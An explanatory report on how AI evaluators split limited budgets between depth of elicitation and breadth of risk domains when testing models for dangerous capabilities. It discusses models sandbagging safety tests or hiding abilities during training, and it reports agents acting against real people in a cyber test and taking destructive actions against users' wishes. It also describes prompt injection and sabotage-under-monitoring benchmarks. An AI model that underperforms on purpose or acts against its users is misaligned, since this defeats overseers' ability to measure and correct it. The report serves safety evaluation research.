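# Depth or Coverage: How to Divide a Limited Budget for Testing AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities

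## What do depth, coverage and false assurance mean in a testing programme?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. Developers need these tests because training gives a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, abilities that nobody specified or can work out from its design. Evaluators group potential harms into risk domains, broad areas each tested as a unit. Typical domains are cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over the model itself.

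Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Governments test too. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It examines leading models before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Independent research groups such as METR also run evaluations.

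Most attention goes to testing in the weeks before release. A US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Testing after release also matters, because new tools and better surrounding software can add to what a released model can do. Some tests may also need to happen earlier, since AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

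*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use test results to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and then to add safeguards, restrict access, delay release or investigate further. But AISI wrote in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it does not aim to designate any system "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and a clean test result is often the best evidence available.

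### Depth and coverage

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that can explain uranium enrichment gives very little help to a novice, who has no centrifuges, but it might give more to a state with a civilian nuclear programme. Evaluators therefore work from threat models, each of which sets out a route to harm, including the actor, the steps, and the point where the AI model would help.

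Depth is how much elicitation effort and expert time one risk domain receives. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training on similar tasks, switch off or defeat its safeguards, and build a scaffold, which is software that supplies the model with tools, memory and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well the model did in a test and how well it could do with more elicitation. Researchers who reran old tests with better scaffolds have sometimes found a very large gap.

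Coverage includes both the number of risk domains that a programme tests and the number of routes to harm that it tests within each domain. The second is easier to overlook. AISI found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not show how much the model would help in the others. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives this as a reason to test across the whole risk model. A programme can therefore include cyber tests and still leave most of that domain untested.

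The two levels are easy to confuse in practice, because an extra route inside biology and an extra week of prompting on an old route both count as more money spent on biology, but only the extra week adds depth. Cutting either depth or coverage can lead to a missed capability, which is a dangerous capability that the model has and the programme did not find.

### The kinds of test, from cheapest to dearest

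Automated question sets cost least. Experts write the questions and a marking scheme once, and software can then put them to any number of models, usually with another language model doing the grading. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 expert-curated chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale has run about 30 leading models on it, and the best reached roughly 67% accuracy, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In 2024 AISI described such question sets as potentially "broad but shallow". They suit cheap screening across many domains to decide where to test further, and AISI has advised against drawing strong claims from them alone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from ten governments and their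 testing bodies, warns that deciding to automate can pull evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

Agent tasks come next. Evaluators place the model in a scaffold and set it a goal that takes many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. AISI went much further in late 2026 with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took control of its research domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Evaluators usually cap this spending with a token budget, which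 limits how many tokens the model may process in one attempt.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. They may follow the defined steps of a scenario, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model can help them towards it. AISI values the insight this gives, but notes that red teamers usually cover fewer areas than automated tests and try each scenario only once.

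Uplift studies are generally the most expensive tests. Researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, which means recruiting and supervising participants and choosing a task that is informative but harmless. The results depend heavily on the task. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. Writing a protocol and carrying out the work are separate obstacles, so a programme that could afford only one of these studies would have tested the model's effect on only one of them.

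### What the budget consists of

A testing budget is more a set of different resources than a single sum of money. It includes computing power, engineers, domain experts, days of access to the model, and secure facilities.

A testing programme can move computing power freely between domains. The $429 spent on one long cyber run could instead pay for chemistry questions. General engineers can switch domains almost as easily, since much of their work (running models, building scaffolds, checking graders) is the same in each. AISI, for example, writes its tests in Inspect, a shared software framework it built.

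A programme cannot reassign a virologist to network intrusion when its cyber team falls behind, and a programme without a virologist cannot replace her judgement with spare computing power. Classified threat models are even harder to move between domains. Detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them, and AISI restricts such material to named staff who need it. AISI's starting list of domains reflected these limits, covering risks that were significant and plausible and for which AISI or a partner had the relevant capability.

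Every domain can use the same days of access at once, but unused days expire. AISI has estimated that light automated testing takes a few days and that its most intensive work, full expert red teaming with possible uplift studies, takes several weeks, which could use up most of a 30-day window. The institute therefore designs and reviews its tests before the model arrives. Evaluators may also get no access. Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, though the institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. To see a model's full capabilities, evaluators also want a version without safety training and the means to train it further.

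Limits on secure facilities hold up testing in one domain at a time. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took sustained action against real people, and did not resume them until it had tightened internet controls and added live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). More money for computing could not have let AISI run those tests during the pause.

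So the trade-off between depth and coverage is large for some resources and almost absent for others. Dropping biology tests frees computing power and engineers for cyber tests, but it leaves the virologist with nothing to do. Adding a domain means hiring its specialists before the tests produce any useful results.

### What a claim of safety assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, examine what must be true for a clean result to support a claim of safety. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones), try to get the model to do them, and trigger some action, such as withholding release, if it succeeds. The procedure relies on an unstated inference that if the evaluators could not get the model to do the tasks, it probably lacks the capability and is safe to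 deploy. That inference depends on three assumptions.

- **Comprehensive threat modelling.** The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, including routes that a malicious actor would find and they might not.
- **Valid proxy tasks.** A model that fails the proxy cannot succeed at the real task. An unexpected way round the proxy breaks this.
- **Adequate elicitation.** The evaluators got out of the model what it can actually do.

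Threat modelling is a matter of coverage, at both levels, and elicitation is a matter of depth. Proxy validity involves some of each and takes domain expertise to get right. The claim depends on all of the assumptions, so confidence in it can be no higher than confidence in the weakest one. Excellent elicitation on cyber tasks does not test a biological route that nobody listed, and a complete list of routes is of little use if the evaluators spent only an afternoon on each.

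How much depth is enough depends on the threat. For misuse by people, evaluators need only elicit more from the model than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be achievable if evaluators have access that the public lacks, such as the ability to fine-tune. That advantage largely disappears once the model is stolen or released for anyone to download, and it may already be small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of company safety policies, quotes one developer as conceding that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than its own risk assessors do. For a model acting on its own, evaluators would have to approach the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim to have done so.

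They propose that regulators make developers publish these assumptions, defend them before outside experts, and halt development if the defence fails. One can accept their analysis without accepting this proposal. A follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. That seems right as far as proof goes. But release decisions are rarely based on proof, and a clean result is still some evidence that the capability is absent. That evidence is stronger the more likely the test was to find the capability if the model had it.

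### Tested thoroughly, tested lightly, not tested

Three outcomes can look alike in a summary. A domain may have been tested thoroughly with a clean result, tested lightly with a clean result, or not tested at all. As an illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Suppose also that a thorough test would find the capability 90% of the time, a light test would find it 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the risk that remains in each case. False assurance is the gap between that risk and the smaller risk that readers think remains.

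| Outcome | Risk that remains | Risk the reader assumes | False assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested thoroughly, clean | 1.1% | 1.1% | none |
| Tested lightly, clean, but read as thorough | 7.2% | 1.1% | 6.1 points |
| Not tested, and the reader knows it | 10% | 10% | none |
| Not tested, but read as thorough and clean | 10% | 1.1% | 8.9 points |

The light test reduced the remaining risk from 10% to 7.2%. It can still leave readers worse informed than no test would have, because they tend to ask about an acknowledged gap in testing but stop asking once they read "no dangerous capability found". Readers would need to know how light the test was, and nobody has a principled way to measure how close elicitation came to the limit of what the model can do. Real evaluators therefore lack the equivalent of the 30% figure in the example.

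The last row is worse still, and in-depth testing can lead to it. A careful, well-publicised cyber evaluation may persuade people that the whole model is safe, when it bears only on cyber. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a warning that lists of risks can also convey a misleading sense of completeness. The American scheme makes the mistake easy. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, it concerns cybersecurity, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so an outsider often cannot tell which row of the table a model belongs in.

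## How much does a shallow test miss?

Evaluators can estimate how much a shallow test misses by repeating it with more effort and seeing how much the result changes. AISI has done this most fully for cyber tasks, where extra effort mostly means more tokens.

### Larger token budgets in cyber tests

Every agent test needs a stopping rule, because an agent that cannot solve a task may keep trying indefinitely. Evaluators cap its tokens, running time, spending or turns (a turn is one action and the result that comes back). Until late 2025, raising the cap mostly made tests more expensive and did little to improve results, because agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes.

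AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes how this changed. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each reran some of their private cyber tasks on models from before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's older history during a run so that it would fit within the amount of text a model can take in at once. The recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks.

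Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

These tests still cost little. An attempt under AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular paid under $1 for its easier tasks and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, used a cyber suite of 71 tasks with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, testing one model on that suite would cost about $3,550. However, AISI and Irregular made too few attempts to measure the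 true success rates precisely, and they could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI sets that reliability at 80%. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend in horizons among models from the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a government planning from the low-budget figures would underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

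The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported earlier in 2026 that the suite's longest task took an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks took eight hours or more, so the estimate is probably longer than any task it is based on. AISI also reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It keeps the cap so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what the models can do. The capped scores are therefore useful for tracking a trend but are a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe.

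### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared token use with human working time on 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. For each task, it used the successful run by any agent that used the fewest tokens. Token use rose with human time as a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Under a fixed token cap, an agent gets a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out partway through the long ones. The score does not distinguish between an agent that ran out of tokens and one that could not do the task.

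In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, an attacker has to work through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have missed that some models could carry it out from start to finish.

The time a task takes a human is only a loose guide to the tokens a model needs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that experts' difficulty ratings were a weak predictor of token use on 500 software tasks. Much of the difference from AISI's result may arise because only three of those tasks were rated as taking more than four hours, and because the paper used ordinary runs while AISI used the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. AISI has checked the relationship only in cyber and software.

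A token cap usually lowers the measured performance of newer models more than that of older ones. An older model tends to get stuck early, so stopping it at 2 million tokens loses little, while a newer one can notice a dead end, go back and try something else. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between generations into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts), reliability on those tasks, and token efficiency. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks where the team could measure it, and greater reliability on all but one. Token efficiency improved less consistently. Much of the progress therefore came on harder tasks, which tend to need larger budgets.

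Still, some models are efficient enough to complete long tasks under a token cap. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt within a cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the same cap, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed it. An evaluator who had run only the capped test could not have known whether GPT-5.5 lacked the ability to complete the sixth task or just needed more tokens.

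### The return on depth outside cyber

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks to see whether the same thing happens elsewhere. All the models used the same simple scaffold and could submit answers repeatedly. The gains below, averaged across models, show the effect of raising the budget from the largest in common use to the team's own cap.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
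|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

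The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The software figures seem to conflict with AISI's blog post, which reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, because the two comparisons start from different token limits. Some published software tests already allow many millions of tokens and capture nearly all of the gain, while an evaluator who allows 1 million misses much of it.

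METR has found little benefit from very large budgets on software tasks. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only modest benefit beyond 5 million. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a fourfold increase to 32 million tokens barely changed the result for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI's March post acknowledged METR's results and left open whether its own finding extended beyond cyber. But METR's measurements include no models released after November 2025, about when AISI began to see large gains, so newer models might behave differently on METR's tasks too.

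Later work on software suggests steady but shrinking returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. They improved throughout, but by less and less, until continuing a long run gave no better return than starting a new one. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reran a revised Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times the original time limit. Smaller open models solved many more tasks with the extra time, but levelled off below the stronger models. The paper calls any fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point".

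Time can matter even more in AI research tasks. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asked agents to write training tasks for another model, a skill relevant to whether AI systems could speed up their own development. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes. At 45 minutes, it struggled mainly with making the tasks the right difficulty, which it could learn only by testing a draft on the other model and adjusting.

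That example fits AISI's explanation that more compute helps most where an agent can check its work. An agent can see whether an exploit opened the target system or a program passed its tests, but it has no such check for medical advice, and on HealthBench every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Yet splitting the same total budget into ten separate attempts instead of one long one raised the HealthBench success rate from 0.50 to 0.78. A case counted as solved if any of the ten answers was good enough, so a user would have to recognise the good one. An experienced clinician often could, but a novice might pick a bad one.

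The return on depth therefore differs by domain. In cyber, spending a few thousand dollars on tokens can turn an apparent failure into a success. In domains that depend on knowledge and offer little feedback, longer runs may reveal almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on expert attempts or studies with human participants. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, so treating those domains like HealthBench relies on analogy.

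### Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Using more tokens is only one way to put more effort into elicitation. Besides better prompts, tools and scaffolds, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists generating several answers and selecting the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning goes further because it changes the model itself. Evaluators give the model brief extra training on similar tasks, then test it on tasks it has not seen.

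The best-known estimate of how much these enhancements help comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). To compare improvements on very different tests, it expresses each one as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C performs as well after enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

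One of the cases Davidson and colleagues surveyed is Toolformer, a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20, and the fine-tuning cost about 0.1% as much as the original training run. Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. AISI later summarised these gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute.

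That estimate is now dated. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any individual figure. They estimated each technique's gain on the kind of task it was meant to help with, and they did not know how far the gains would add up when the techniques were combined. Some of the techniques have since become part of ordinary training. Asking a model to think step by step improved results on many benchmarks in their survey as much as using more than 9 times the training compute would have, and today's reasoning models do it by default.

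Newer studies find smaller gains from elaborate scaffolds, at least in software. METR compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated 50% time horizon of less than one hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's scaffold, although METR could not run the two on identical tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* likewise attributes most of the gap between scaffolds on Terminal-Bench to time limits, since slower scaffolds caught up when given more time.

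The best method can also depend on the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of spending the same number of tokens on 15 hard coding problems, using Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, producing several independent answers and keeping the best solved 80% of the problems, while trying an answer, reading the errors and revising it solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent answers solved 78% and revision solved 93%. The comparison covers only 15 problems and one older model, but it suggests that an elicitation method chosen in small-budget trials may not be reliable for larger ones.

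These studies use different units from Davidson and colleagues, so they do not update the 5-to-20 figure. They suggest that, for current coding agents, a simple scaffold with a generous budget achieves most of the performance evaluators can elicit. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that a scaffold built for a particular benchmark can change results substantially.

### When a deeper test lowers the estimate

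A shallow test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Leading models do better than experts on written tests of biological protocols and laboratory troubleshooting, which suggests that they could coach a novice through dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the 153-person trial that CSIS cites, tested that inference in a real laboratory.

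The participants had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus and included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received no protocol and had to work out which materials to ask for.

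The main endpoint was completing cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers out of them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Other measures showed some benefit. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main endpoint.

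The trial's main weakness is that few participants finished. Its planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk.

The trial was deep in its laboratory work but fairly shallow in its elicitation. It used real cells, real equipment and nearly 24,000 scheduled hours of participants' time, which no question set can match. Elicitation was limited to what novices could manage after four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. The researchers had at least switched off the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. We can learn a good deal from the result about beginners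 using 2025 models, but much less about a trained biologist using a current one. Quoting it as evidence that AI does not help people make pathogens would give the same false assurance as a light test.

METR has seen a similar gap in software, where agents generally do better on its benchmarks than in messier real work. It therefore treats a benchmark score as a rough upper bound on practical ability, but this only holds if the agent was tested with a generous budget.

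### How deep is deep enough?

Irregular looks at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small budget, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. Cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests that setting the budget at the low point gets the most information for the money.

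The dip in cost per success is a good guide to efficient spending, but it may come at a budget well below the one needed to reach a model's limit. Suppose ten attempts cost $100 in total and two succeed, so each success costs $50. Raising the budget to $270 produces a third success, and the average rises to $90. The smaller budget is better value for an evaluator, but an attacker who wants to get into a particular network would gladly pay $90. If the extra success comes on a task that nothing else had solved, the cheaper test has missed a capability.

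AISI is also working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. The idea is to keep raising the budget until the model stops reaching new tasks, and to treat the result as informative only from that point. McFadyen and colleagues used a related rule for the overall score. They took the gain over the last doubling of the budget and converted it into a rate per tenfold increase:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

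If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, g is about 10 points per tenfold increase, and the test stopped too soon. They treated any g under 1 point as a plateau. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million.

The rule is strict. On 71 tasks with five attempts each, two late successes in 355 attempts are enough to count as continued growth. A plateau can also be misleading. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while Mythos Preview did so because it had already completed most of the steps. In other tests, a curve may flatten only because the agent hit a time or turn limit. Outsiders usually cannot check any of this, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed (mostly company announcements, model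 documentation and leaderboards) gave no token limit.

The budget a test needs also depends on whose behaviour the test is meant to predict. In a master's thesis from Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and time. AISI already uses elicitation experiments to compare what actors with different skills and resources could achieve.

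Some common budgets are hard to defend once a test specifies the attacker it represents. An attempt of up to 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, so almost any criminal could afford more than the 2.5 million tokens AISI's cap allows, and a state could afford vastly more. A biological attacker is more likely to be limited by laboratory skill and months of work than by tokens, so a realistic test would spend its money on recruiting people who resemble that attacker.

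Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse is that testers should get more out of the model than attackers would. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests checking this by comparing the labour and skill of the test team with those of the attackers. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outnumber and be more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

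The comparison holds only while the model and the tools around it stay the same. A company that keeps the model on its own secure servers can rerun the tests when elicitation methods improve and respond if the results get worse. If it publishes the model for download, the test team has to anticipate every improvement that any researcher might later make, and Redwood doubts that any team could.

Redwood treats deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, as a separate problem. A model might recognise a safety test and perform badly on purpose. Giving such a model 50 million tokens instead of 2 million would not help, since it could also fail on purpose over a longer run. The usual remedies are to prompt a version trained to comply with every request, or to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task until it does as well as it can.

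Fine-tuning removes sandbagging only if the model sandbags on the training tasks as well as on the test, because otherwise the training has nothing to correct. The people or programs grading it must also be able to recognise a poor effort, which becomes difficult once the model can do things they cannot. A model might even avoid trying its best strategies during training, so that training never rewards them.

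Researchers can test a remedy by building models that hide an ability unless given a password, then checking whether fine-tuning recovers it without the password. The test works only for abilities researchers already know how to bring out. Redwood's author thought the models of the time were not capable enough to sandbag selectively. Evaluators would have to make that judgement again for each new model.

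## What goes unseen when domains are left out?

Testers who spend their whole budget on cyber get no direct evidence about biology, persuasion or loss of control, and they may miss parts of cyber as well.

### Gaps inside a tested domain

AISI reported in 2024 that performance varied greatly between areas of cyber, but gave no figures. More detailed evidence of gaps within a domain comes from tests of how AI agents behave. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 such benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, and records which of ten risks each one mainly tests.

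Seven of the 40 benchmarks cover an agent's memory, but the six devoted to it all simulate attacks, in which someone plants malicious content in the material an agent stores or retrieves. None of the six tests for memory failures that happen without an attacker. For example, a long-running agent has to condense its older history, as AISI's agents did in their 50-million-token runs, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. The three benchmarks on harm to an agent's surroundings are also narrow, dealing almost entirely with household hazards and leaving out other routes to harm, such as malicious add-ons that spread through the software agents use.

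Results do sometimes carry over within a domain. One of the benchmarks, AgentDojo, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Li and colleagues compared model rankings across its banking, Slack, travel and office settings and found that they agreed closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92. An evaluator short of money could probably have dropped one or two of those settings, but would need to have tested all of them at least once to know that.

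### Which risks have many tests

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared widely used benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code singles out four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

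The team chose five benchmarks that leading developers often report and a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. For a sample of 597 questions, experts marked which of the code's listed capabilities and tendencies each one tested. The team then tried three language models on the sample and used the most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The code does not link those capabilities and tendencies to the four risks, so the team made the links itself.

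| Risk | Questions linked to it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The last column counts only questions on persuasion or deception, CBRN knowledge, offensive cyber skills, and autonomy or self-reasoning. Most of the manipulation questions are about hallucination (104,640) or social bias (56,249). Many of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions, which the team included because a wrong answer counts as a false statement. Most of the loss-of-control questions are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research.

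These counts describe a few famous benchmarks, and developers use many others. The team left out coding tests and SecureBio's biology tests, although its own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported the biology tests. Specialised tests already existed for some of the empty categories. Li and colleagues list RepliBench, a 2025 set of 86 tasks on self-replication, and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an agent can carry out sabotage while a monitor watches. The number of questions is also a poor measure of depth. One attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack would count as a single item, but we would learn more about cyber offence from it than from all 31 questions in the table.

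A follow-up from September 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), used tests made for safety. It ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, covering all four risks. Coverage was still uneven. Two language models graded 12,039 of the answers, of which 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 loss of control. These figures are only a rough guide to the balance because they exclude answers that a fixed rule could mark.

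Li and colleagues found a different pattern in tests of agents. Nine of their 40 benchmarks mainly cover risks from interactions between agents, six mainly cover privacy, and six mainly cover loss of control. None mainly tests robustness, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request or an early step goes wrong. All six on loss of control date from 2025 or 2026, so that gap has begun to close.

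Because these studies compare tests with a list of risks, they cannot reveal a risk missing from the list. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well people already understood the risk. Of these, 170 test known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Another 33 search for new versions of risks that researchers already expect. Only two look for problems that nobody had foreseen. Yu and colleagues credit such searches with finding tasks on which larger models do worse and groups of agents that copy one another's mistakes.

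### Do capabilities rise together?

One argument for narrow coverage is that general-purpose models tend to improve at everything at once, so testing one domain in depth also gives some information about the others. The best evidence for this comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It compared how models ranked on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

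With a correlation of 0.68, the model that scores higher on one benchmark would also score higher on the other about three times in four, if scores follow a bell-shaped distribution. But the figure probably overstates what an evaluator can infer about a new model. Epoch AI points out that correlations look higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart, because those models differ on almost any task. An evaluator deciding whether to skip biology needs to know how much models of the same generation differ, and the correlation among those models is likely to be lower.

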